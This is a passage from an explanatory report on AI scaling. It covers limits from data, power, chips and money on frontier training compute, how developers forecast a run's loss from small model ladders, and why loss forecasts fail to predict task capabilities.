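Hoffmann's formula cannot describe reuse, because it has only one symbol for the amount of text. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate the number of unique tokens, D, from the total number the model sees, T:

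L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens it is ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats. The quantity h measures how far training falls short, and the loss moves from L₀ towards the floor, E, as h shrinks. A larger network reduces a/N^α, and more training reduces b/T^β whether or not the text is new. The term c × N^γ/D^δ represents overfitting, in which a network memorises its training text instead of learning patterns that carry over to other text. This term grows with the size of the network and shrinks only with more unique text.

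Extra passes over the same text therefore reduce only b/T^β. Even with unlimited compute, there is a best network size, which we can find by setting the derivative of the other two terms to zero:

N* = (aα × D^δ / (cγ))^(1/(α+γ))

With a fixed supply of unique data, networks past a certain size do worse, and the best loss stays above E, the irreducible loss, until someone finds more unique data. In Hoffmann's formula, by contrast, adding parameters always lowers the loss.

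Bryant and Liu found such a best size in a toy problem, recognising handwritten digits, where it was about 250,000 parameters for 60,000 images. They also compared their formula with five others on nine sets of runs, holding back either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. Their formula had the lowest median error in 16 of 18 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was predicting the larger-compute runs on TinyStories, one of only two language sets in the study with repeated text. So there is decent evidence that a fixed stock of data creates its own floor, but little evidence about where that floor lies for a frontier model.

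Images and video could enlarge the stock of training data. Epoch AI counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online. At 22 tokens for each image or second, they add about 400 trillion tokens, though it is unclear how much a model would learn about language from them. The top of the study's range for data, about 20,000 trillion tokens, rests on more generous assumptions: 6,000 trillion tokens of text, images and video, a doubling by 2030, a filter that keeps the best fifth, and ten passes over what is left. Since this figure already includes repetition, multiplying it by four again would count repetition twice.

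Developers can also have models write new training text. The 2024 study estimated how much compute this would take for a new model trained with ten times the compute of the model that writes its text. If the new model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, the writing model would have about √10, or 3.2, times fewer parameters. Letting the writing model reason step by step takes ten times as many operations per useful token, but raises the quality of its text to roughly that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so writing all the text takes 10 × 2 × (N/3.2) × D, or about 6.3ND, operations. Training the new model on it takes another 6ND, so using synthetic data would only about double the total compute.

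The weakness of training on model-generated text is that much of it is hard to check. A program can test code and verify many mathematical answers, but checks on other writing are imperfect and let errors through, and a model that learns too much from such output can get worse. In 2024, Epoch AI had not seen this method work at the scale of frontier pre-training and left it out of its estimates. If it works for most kinds of text, the stock of human writing will no longer limit compute.

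### Power and chips

To estimate power, Epoch AI started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip draws about 1,700 watts with cooling and other equipment, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, 8-bit arithmetic by a factor of two and longer runs by a factor of three, so the run would need about 200 times the power of Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. It guessed that the best-supplied US developer could get about 8 gigawatts for one run in 2030, spread over several sites.

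That guess now looks cautious. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data centres had 0.6 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2024 and 1.9 a year later, and the company forecasts more than 10 in 2027. Only part of this capacity could go into one training run, because OpenAI also needs it for experiments and serving customers. Delays in connecting to the grid could still stall growth. The 2024 study found that gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, while a grid connection takes about five and a new transmission line about ten.

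The same study projected that chip supply would allow training on the equivalent of 100 million H100s by 2030, with a range of 20 to 400 million. Most of the uncertainty came from chip packaging and the supply of fast memory. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s for all uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the computing power of newly sold chips is growing 2.5-fold a year.

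The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Running all of them for three months would give about 9e27 FLOP under Nesov's assumptions about speed, nearly twenty times the estimate for Grok 4. Meta's Hyperion site is expected to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, which could give about 2.3e28 FLOP in the same time. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

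Training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the supply of chips. Part of this growth came from developers taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 per cent of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their share started at 20 per cent and grew by a third each year, it would reach about 80 per cent within five years. Longer training runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* suggests that runs could stop getting longer around 2027, although developers could then use more chips at once.

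### How fast a run can finish

More chips help only if they can exchange data fast enough. Multiplying two square matrices of width d takes about 2d³ operations but only 3d² memory reads and writes. Spreading a model over more chips cuts its matrices into smaller pieces, until reading and writing take longer than the arithmetic. In 2024, Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated that chips would sit idle for much of a three-month training run if it used more than about 2e28 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* explains their result.

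A developer willing to pay for idle chips could go further, up to a "latency wall" at about 2e31. Training proceeds in steps, each of which processes a batch of B tokens and then updates the model. With 20 tokens per parameter, a run needs 20N/B steps. In each step, data must pass forwards and backwards through n layers, with two matrix multiplications per layer and a delay after each one. All the steps fit into the run only if

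N ≤ (run time × B) / (80 × n × delay)

A three-month training run with batches of 4 million tokens and a delay of 9 microseconds could train a 120-layer model with at most about 400 trillion parameters, which corresponds to 2e31 FLOP. Because compute grows with the square of the number of parameters, a run three times as long could use nine times as much compute.

Larger batches would raise both limits, but beyond a certain size they make each token less useful. That size appears to grow with the scale of training. Epoch AI calculated that if it grows as Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated, the efficiency limit would rise from 2e28 to about 3e30. The lower figure therefore depends on batch size as well as on 2024 hardware. By Nesov's estimates, developers will reach 2e28 with their 2028 models, which would show whether that limit holds.

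### When the money runs out

The limit on spending is the hardest of these to put a date on. From 2022 to 2026, the speed of frontier training systems grew about 3.55-fold a year, while the amount of computing a dollar could buy grew only about 1.4-fold a year. Nesov calculated in 2025 that continuing this trend would take a $140 billion system in 2028 and a $770 billion system in 2030. He considered the first borderline plausible and the second very unlikely unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once spending stops growing, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. At 1.4-fold a year, it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase he projected for 2022 to 2028.

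Commenters thought this too pessimistic. One suggested that chipmakers might have to give up their large profit margins, which could cut costs by up to 60 per cent, but Nesov replied that this would save less than three of the 22 years. Another expected growth of 1.56-fold a year because factories would keep expanding. The same increase would then take about 17 years, which is still a severe slowdown.

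Nesov's 2026 estimates show a gentler one:

| Year of model | Power for pre-training, GW | Pre-training compute, FLOP | Tokens wanted, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 | 1.3e27 | 160 |
| 2027 | 1 | 6e27 | 350 |
| 2028 | 3 | 2e28 | 900 |
| 2029 | 5 | 8e28 | 1,800 |
| 2030 | 7 | 1e29 | 2,000 |
| 2031 | 11 | 2.2e29 | 3,000 |

In his forecast, compute grows almost fourfold a year until 2028 and about 2.2-fold a year after that. From 2027, training models of the ideal size would need more than the 200 trillion unique tokens he assumes are available. He expects developers to make up each shortfall by repeating data and training larger models, with each covering half the gap on a logarithmic scale. For 2028, that means about 2.1 passes over the data and a model 2.1 times the ideal size.

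Lenders have so far been more willing to finance compute than the 2025 argument might suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which announced the project when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Google and Broadcom, which profit from the chips, agreed to cover part of the losses if payments stop. Investors lent another $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5 per cent interest. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, its spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

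This makes scaling less likely to stop for lack of money in the next year or two, but it doesn't remove the financial limit. Epoch AI expects the world's capital spending on AI to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. Once the leading developers use most of the chips, fourfold growth would require this spending to more than double every year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to over $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

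Construction also takes longer as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* guesses that each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of compute adds about a year, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to 2035. A developer could offset some of this delay by putting a larger share of its chips into one run.

### How far known methods reach

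Epoch AI's 2024 forecast of 2e29 FLOP for 2030 is close to Nesov's forecasts of 1e29 for 2030 and 2.2e29 for 2031. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both extend many of the same trends in chips and power. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again judged continued growth feasible. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown, and AI that automates research as a possible cause of faster growth.

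A run of 2e29 is about 2.2 orders of magnitude above the starting point of 1.3e27. The 2024 study's range for power across several sites gives a gap of 1.2 to 3.2 orders of magnitude. Much of that gap lies beyond the point where unique text runs out under Nesov's assumptions, so developers could cover it only with heavy reuse of text, synthetic data or a method that needs less text.

These bounds don't measure how much extra compute would improve a model. A 2e29 FLOP training run would need the same number of chips and the same power even if the loss curve had flattened at 1e28 FLOP.

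## How the result of the next training run is forecast

The bounds on text, chips and power concern runs several years away. A developer can say more about its next run, because small experiments predict the loss. The developer first fixes a recipe (the architecture, data mixture, optimiser and training schedule) and uses it to train a series of small models, called a model ladder. Engineers fit a scaling law to the ladder's losses and extend it to the size of the planned run. Once that run starts, they compare its loss with the forecast. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, call this workflow commonplace and give Chinchilla, Google's PaLM and GPT-4 as examples.

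### Fixing the recipe

A scaling law holds for the training recipe it was fitted to, so a law fitted to last year's recipe is a poor guide to a model built with this year's. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) uses the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families. Models within a family differ only in their numbers of parameters and training tokens. The paper fits Hoffmann's formula to each family, and all five constants often differ dramatically between families.

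The same problem arises if the developer changes the recipe after training the ladder. Some of the effects that Choshen and colleagues list are large. Removing duplicates from the training text of Pythia, a family of open models, lowered the loss by roughly 5 per cent. In another experiment, using a different kind of training text changed the loss by about 10 per cent. Pythia's developers also corrected inconsistencies in their code, and the two versions of their 6.9-billion-parameter model differ in loss by 40 per cent. For comparison, doubling the training tokens of a 400-million-parameter model lowered its loss by only about 4 per cent.

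A fault in the data or code can do far more damage to a forecast than an imprecise curve can. The developer will notice the fault if it affects only the large run. If it also affects the smaller runs in the ladder, the developer may miss it, because the large model will perform as poorly as forecast.

Some training settings have to change as the model grows. One is the learning rate, the size of the optimiser's adjustments at each step. Gadre and colleagues used a rate of 0.003 for models of up to 1.4 billion parameters but 0.0003 for their largest, which had 6.9 billion. They could try several configurations at both of their largest sizes. A frontier developer can't do that at full size, because each attempt would cost as much as the run itself, so it has to rely on a rule for carrying settings over from small models to large ones.

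If the rule for choosing training settings fails, the large run's loss ends above the curve, even though the curve was right for well-tuned models. Poor settings for the smallest models raise their losses, which makes loss seem to fall faster with scale than it does, so the forecast is too optimistic.

### Training the ladder

Gadre and colleagues began with 435 small models of 10 to 500 million parameters, all trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They varied network width and depth, batch size and a few other settings, and kept the models with the lowest loss for their compute. They discarded a group that did better than the general trend, probably because its batch sizes gave it more training steps. They then picked four of the remaining configurations, with 11, 79, 154 and 411 million parameters.

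The ladder for the main forecast of loss had only five runs. Each of the four configurations was trained at 20 tokens per parameter, and the smallest was trained again at 320. Together the runs used 2.4e19 FLOP, or about 100 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, and the 411-million-parameter model accounted for about five-sixths of that. Training the 6.9-billion-parameter model took about 17,000 A100-hours.

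With a ladder this short, random differences between runs can distort the forecast. Choshen and colleagues found that one atypical model can spoil a whole fit. In the Pythia family, adding the 2.8-billion-parameter model to the ladder could make the forecast worse, even though it was closer in size to the target. The usual check, predicting a held-out part of the ladder from the rest, did not identify the atypical models. Choshen and colleagues recommend about five models as a safe minimum. They prefer adding models of new sizes over training the same one several times, since each new size also brings a new random start.

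They also tested a shortcut for developers who can train only one small model. It borrows the constants for model size, A and α, from another model family and fits the remaining constants to the new model. Using checkpoints (saved intermediate states) of 1-billion-parameter OLMo models, it predicted the loss of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo to within 1 per cent. It did much worse on OPT, Meta's open model family, where forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37 per cent when made from an 8.7-billion-parameter model, 25 per cent from a 13-billion-parameter model and 15 per cent from a 30-billion-parameter model.

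Large runs can also become unstable, with sudden jumps in the loss that did not occur in the small runs. Gadre and colleagues added an extra normalisation step inside the network, which makes it less sensitive to the learning rate, and a small penalty that keeps its raw outputs from growing too large. These measures reduce the risk, but a large run can still become unstable even if all the small runs were stable.

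### Fitting the curve and extending it

If each training run uses ten times the compute of the one before, a power law with a floor implies that each drop in loss is a constant fraction of the previous drop. Suppose three such runs have losses of 2.201, 2.055 and 1.951. The drops are 0.146 and 0.104, so the fraction is 0.71. The next run should lower the loss by 0.71 × 0.104, or 0.074, to 1.877. All future drops, including that one, add up to 0.074 / (1 − 0.71), or about 0.26, which puts the floor at about 1.69.

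Now let the middle run come out 0.01 too high, at 2.065, an error of half a per cent. The forecasts change as follows:

| Forecast | Middle loss 2.055 | Middle loss 2.065 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 1.71 times the compute | 1.931 | 1.927 | 0.2% |
| Loss with 10 times the compute | 1.877 | 1.855 | 1.1% |
| Floor | 1.69 | 1.36 | 20% |

An error that hardly affects the forecast for the next run changes the estimated floor by a fifth, so a developer can forecast that run well with a ladder that is nearly useless for estimating the limit.

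Real ladders vary model size and tokens separately, because developers often train a model on more text than Hoffmann's ratio recommends. Such over-training wastes some training compute but gives a smaller model, which is cheaper to run afterwards. Gadre and colleagues wanted a formula that covers this case. They started from Hoffmann's formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and assumed that α and β are equal. With M for the number of tokens per parameter, D is M × N and compute is C = 6MN². Solving for N and D and substituting gives

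L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^(−η)) × C^(−η)

where η is α/2, and a and b are A and B multiplied by 6^η. For any fixed M, the reducible loss is a straight line against compute on logarithmic axes. A different M shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, and this is roughly what they saw for ratios between 20 and 640. At 5 tokens per parameter the models fell off the trend, so the formula fails for badly under-trained models.

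A developer can use each run more fully by fitting the curve to its intermediate checkpoints as well as its final loss. In Choshen and colleagues' comparison, this made forecasts considerably more accurate, provided they dropped checkpoints from the first 10 billion tokens of training, when the loss is erratic. For some model families, including OPT and Pythia, dropping these checkpoints cut the error from over 15 per cent to between 4 and 10 per cent. The cutoff applies to early checkpoints of long runs. All five runs in Gadre and colleagues' ladder finished before 10 billion tokens, and their final losses still gave a good forecast.

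### How close the forecasts have come

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that each used at most 1/10,000 as much compute, and wrote in its 2023 technical report that the forecast was accurate. This is good evidence that extrapolating from small runs can work over four orders of magnitude of compute. But it is a single case, reported by the company that made the forecast, and developers have less reason to publish forecasts that fail.

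Gadre and colleagues give more detail. They tested their ladder on two larger models trained on RedPajama, a public text collection. One was a heavily over-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, and the other had 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens. They also forecast the models' average error rate on 17 standard tasks, using a second formula that links error to loss:

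Err(L) = ε − k × e^(−γL)

Here ε is roughly the error rate from random guessing, and k and γ are fitted constants. The ladder for this forecast also included a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which raised the compute it required about elevenfold.

| Quantity forecast | Model | Approximate extrapolation in compute | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.4 billion parameters | 300× | 0.7% |
| Loss | 6.9 billion parameters | 300× | 0.7% |
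| Average task error | 1.4 billion parameters | 20× | 3.6% |
| Average task error | 6.9 billion parameters | 20× | 0.05% |

The 0.05 per cent error was partly luck. For models of the same size trained on two other text collections, the errors were 0.42 and 2.94 per cent. Removing the 1.4-billion-parameter model from the ladder raised the original error to 10.64 per cent. A 154-million-parameter model could already do clearly better than chance on all 17 tasks, so the test left out abilities that appear only in larger models. Forecasts for single tasks were much less reliable.

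The forecasts of loss are more convincing, although they were not entirely blind, because Gadre and colleagues chose the four configurations for the ladder partly by checking whether the trend through them matched their larger models. Loss was also not predictable on every kind of text. For models trained on a filtered English collection, the loss on code was often far from the forecast, while the loss on German was predictable.

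Choshen and colleagues held back the largest model in each family and predicted its loss from the smaller ones, fitting more than 1,000 scaling laws. The best error they typically obtained was about 4 per cent, compared with an average of 18 per cent from assuming that the largest model would merely match the smaller ones. They consider forecasts with errors of up to 20 per cent still useful for choosing between many designs, since published experiments report differences of 4 to 50 per cent. In the Pythia family, forecasts for a model 34 times larger were still reliable.

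The difference between 4 per cent and 0.7 per cent is probably due largely to control over the recipe. Gadre and colleagues designed their ladder for forecasting, while Choshen and colleagues had to use model families that were already published. A frontier laboratory's position is closer to that of Gadre and colleagues, but its runs are far larger. Their target runs took at most about 7.6e21 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of 1e26. For runs of 1e26 FLOP and above, the public has to rely mostly on what developers say about their own forecasts.

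### Comparing the run with the forecast

An engineer can also forecast a large run's final loss from its own checkpoints, without the ladder. The number of parameters is fixed during the run, so E + A/N^α in Hoffmann's formula is one constant, and only B/D^β shrinks as training continues. The engineer fits that constant, B and β to the losses at the checkpoints. Choshen and colleagues found that this generally works from about a third of the way through, so the developer of a three-month run would have a second forecast after about one month.

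The two forecasts should agree. If the large run's loss is higher than forecast from the ladder of small runs, by more than chance can explain, the cause could be a learning rate that did not transfer, a damaged batch of data, or a real bend in the scaling curve. The engineers can't identify the cause from the gap alone, so they have to check for faults before concluding that the curve has bent.

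Forecasters also have to allow for the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss further. A model halfway through a long run therefore tends to have a higher loss than a finished model trained on the same number of tokens. Choshen and colleagues ignored this effect in their fits and still got useful forecasts, but they suggest it may explain some of the errors.

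### From compute to months

If compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months to grow by a factor of k. At the fivefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier training runs since 2020, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, and four months bring a factor of 1.7. The slower rates in this table come from Nesov's forecast for the years to 2031 and from his estimate of how fast chips get cheaper:

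| Growth in compute per year | Factor after four months | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold, the trend since 2020 | 1.71 | 17 months |
| 4-fold, roughly Nesov's forecast to 2028 | 1.59 | 20 months |
| 2.2-fold, his forecast after 2028 | 1.30 | 35 months |
| 1.4-fold, cheaper chips alone | 1.12 | 82 months |

A factor of 1.7 is a small step on a scaling curve. The two invented laws, with floors of 1.7 and 1.5, agree at the largest run so far and differ by only 0.3 per cent after this step, so a developer who had picked the wrong one could still forecast the next run very accurately.

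That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the loss changes so little in four months. On the curve with the higher floor, using 1.7 times as much compute lowers the loss from 1.951 to 1.932. A forecast of no improvement would therefore be wrong by only 1 per cent, hardly worse than the 0.7 per cent error in the best public test. A short-term forecast is useful only if its error is small compared with the expected improvement.

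The small step also assumes that the developer keeps the recipe of its last large model. If the recipe is new, the forecast has to start from the largest model in the new ladder, which may use hundreds or thousands of times less compute than the target. GPT-4 was such a case. The forecast from its ladder spanned a gap in compute equal to almost six years of growth at the current rate, but OpenAI could train the small models with the recipe it was about to use for the large one. Nobody can do that for a model six years away, because its recipe does not exist yet.

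Training compute can also be a poor measure of progress. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, in many cases far less. That is under a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. A Chinese press account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes rare loss curves, revealing three powerful internal models"), reports the disclosure and an explanation from Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed so much that total training compute is a much worse guide to a model's ability than the model's loss is. A forecaster who counts only FLOP would miss most of the improvement from better algorithms.

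New methods can have a large effect even over a few months. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses OpenAI has published. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. Over four months, the old rate gives a fall of 0.007 and the new rate gives 0.052. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. Forecasters could have predicted much of it from a ladder trained with the new methods, but not from the public record of earlier models, which did not use those methods.

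### When the next model already exists

Much of what determines a training result four months away is already settled. A run that will finish by then has to use chips already installed, or nearly so, and a recipe the developer has largely chosen. The run may also be far enough along for its own checkpoints to give a good forecast.

Sometimes the next model has already finished pre-training, so its developer can measure its loss, while outsiders still have to forecast it. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has measured the loss of three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and uses the one with the lowest loss as its strongest internal model. The August model already came within 0.001 of the loss of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. OpenAI has also published the loss of an unreleased model from November.

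A run's date is less certain than its loss. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that the company has moved the start of pre-training for its next model "from November to January". The reasons were security and alignment. No outsider can check either date, but the commentary points out that Anthropic mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. A postponed run can still reach the loss predicted from its ladder, but a forecast of the state of AI in a particular month would be wrong.

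Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss "can be used to forecast the strength of a model after its pretraining". His view carries weight because he was the first author of the 2020 study of scaling laws and has seen the internal data. However, he is describing the base model. He notes in the same article that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a correct forecast of loss leaves out whatever that stage adds.

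It also leaves out which new abilities a lower loss will bring. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity (the same quantity as loss) reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test set. He writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. 机器之心 reports that the company's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year, it would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

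The run after next is even harder to forecast because its recipe is still undecided. Pachocki reports that AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models, and he thinks a wave of fundamental advances in pre-training is conceivable as soon as 2027. If he is right, a ladder trained today could soon reflect an outdated recipe and overestimate the loss of later models. A forecast beyond the next run can therefore be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

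### Two claims about "line of sight"

In April 2026, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, claimed "line of sight" to much better models. A lab can support this kind of forecast with training runs it already has, and OpenAI's loss had been falling at the faster rate since about February. The forecast held up. Later that year, OpenAI's models produced what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

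In the same interview with Kantrowitz, Brockman also said of text models reaching AGI, "We see line of sight." But no ladder has AGI as its target, because nobody knows what loss AGI would require or whether a lower loss would be enough. OpenAI would also have to reach AGI through a series of later runs whose recipes it has not yet chosen. Brockman may be right, but the success of that year's models is only weak evidence that he is.

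He was more cautious when Kantrowitz asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models. He answered, "Absolutely, yes," and called the choice a bet.

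## Why a forecast of loss is not a forecast of capabilities

A developer who can forecast the next model's loss to within 1 per cent still has to work out what that model will be able to do. Developers usually start by forecasting the loss from compute, using a model ladder. They then convert the loss into a task score, such as the share of exam questions answered correctly, using a second curve fitted to models already trained. Gadre and colleagues' formula for average task error is one such curve. Some forecasters replace the loss on general text with the loss on the task itself, as *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes in its review of earlier work.

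### Where the second step breaks

Loss is an average over every token in the test text, and an ability may depend on very few of them. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the result of a multiplication, and a better model raises the probability of the right result from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by ln 9, or 2.20 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.00022 nats. Gadre and colleagues' forecasts of loss were off by 0.7 per cent. At a loss of 2, that error is 0.014 nats, about sixty times the fall in average loss. A model could therefore learn to multiply without visibly changing the loss curve.

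A model can also have a low average loss and still make a mistake that makes its output useless. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports an objection from Google DeepMind researchers that a low perplexity score does not prove accuracy. If a model copies a 10,000-token program and gets one token wrong, with a loss of 5 nats on that token, the error adds only 0.0005 nats to the average loss, but the program may fail to run.

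For a single answer, the link between loss and score is exact. If the answer is one token long and the model draws it at random from its own probabilities, then

expected score = e^(−ℓ)

where ℓ is the loss on that answer. A loss of 0.69 gives an expected score of 50 per cent. But Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that ℓ is not the overall loss. Loss varies from document to document, and the training text may contain nothing like the question.

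Researchers disagree about whether two models with the same overall loss have the same abilities. Liu and colleagues (2023) found that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models with the same loss had the same capabilities if they were pre-trained on the same data, even with different architectures and tokenizers. Both results can be right, because Liu and colleagues compared models after fine-tuning. The 2025 result is useful to a developer who keeps the same data and already has a model at the loss in question, but it does not help with a loss that no model has reached.

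### Abilities that appear at a certain loss

An ability is called emergent if the task score stays at chance until some point and then rises. Researchers first defined that point by model size, calling an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller models lacked it. Size became a less reliable guide to ability when small models trained on a lot of text began to beat much larger ones. LLaMA-13B, for example, outperformed the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, with less training compute. Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss and present in models with lower loss.

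"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" reports on models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. For each task, the three models fell on the same curve of score against loss. On eight tasks, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, the score improved from the start. On the other four, it stayed at chance until the loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then climbed. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the school mathematics problems of GSM8K in English and Chinese.

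Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters, on up to 500 billion tokens. All of them scored close to chance on the same four tasks. A developer who had only these models could not have told from their scores whether the next one would do better.

Knowing the threshold would not be enough either. For a fixed amount of text, Du and colleagues derive the model size at which an ability appears:

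N ≥ N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

Here η is the loss threshold, L∞ is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach on that amount of text, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. With Hoffmann's α of 0.34, reaching a threshold 0.05 nats above L∞ requires a model nearly eight times larger than reaching one 0.10 nats above it. A small error in the estimate of L∞ can therefore cause a large error in the forecast of when models will gain an ability.

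The figure of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer. Du and colleagues also caution that larger models may not bring new thresholds.

### How a smooth probability becomes a jump

Some jumps come from how a test is scored. A multiple-choice answer usually counts as right if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other option. The score therefore also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer does not determine.

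Take five invented models, each with twice the previous one's probability for the right answer. The two questions below are equally hard by that measure, but question B has a more tempting wrong option:

| Model | Probability of right answer | Loss on right answer | Best wrong option, question A | Best wrong option, question B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.05 (model is wrong) | 0.10 (model is wrong) |
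| 2 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 0.08 (wrong) | 0.16 (wrong) |
| 3 | 0.08 | 2.53 | 0.11 (wrong) | 0.22 (wrong) |
| 4 | 0.16 | 1.83 | 0.14 (right) | 0.28 (wrong) |
| 5 | 0.32 | 1.14 | 0.17 (right) | 0.34 (wrong) |

The loss on the right answer falls by the same 0.69 nats at every step. Accuracy would jump from 0 to 100 per cent between models 3 and 4 on a test of questions like A, but would stay at 0 throughout on a test of questions like B. A forecaster who knew the second and third columns perfectly could not tell which would happen.

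*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect in five families of open models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, the paper calculated the correlation between the models' scores and their training compute. When the score was the log probability of the right answer, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a science test. When that probability was divided by the total for all the options, the share fell to about 40 per cent. Converting the result into right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

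These fluctuations do not cancel out over a large test. A wrong option changes the score only when its probability rises above or falls below that of the right one, so a gain on one question need not offset a loss on another. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of each wrong option separately, but are unsure it would work. Among questions with the same probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

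A smoother score might not have given advance warning. Du and colleagues repeated their tests on MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of all the probabilities. Improvement still began at about the same loss. Counting answers as right or wrong explains some jumps, but it probably does not fully explain the four thresholds at a loss of 2.2.

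### Are task scores predictable after all?

Two 2025 studies seem to disagree about how often the second step works. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from Gadre and colleagues' experiments. On 18 of them (39 per cent), scores followed a straight line when plotted against a transformed loss. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend.

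Small changes in the set-up also changed the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' data but improved steadily in another group's. The two groups used different architectures, prompts and numbers of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also mattered. On a conversational question-answering task, one training dataset looked better than another when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on program code.

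At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and forecast the score directly from compute:

−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A and α are constants fitted to each task. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model scores 50 per cent at some budget. The scores are 6, 18, 33, 50, 65, 76 and 84 per cent as the budget rises in tenfold steps from a thousandth of that amount to a thousand times it. The formula can therefore follow an S-curve with only two constants.

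| | Lourie and colleagues | Krajewski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 46 | 12 |
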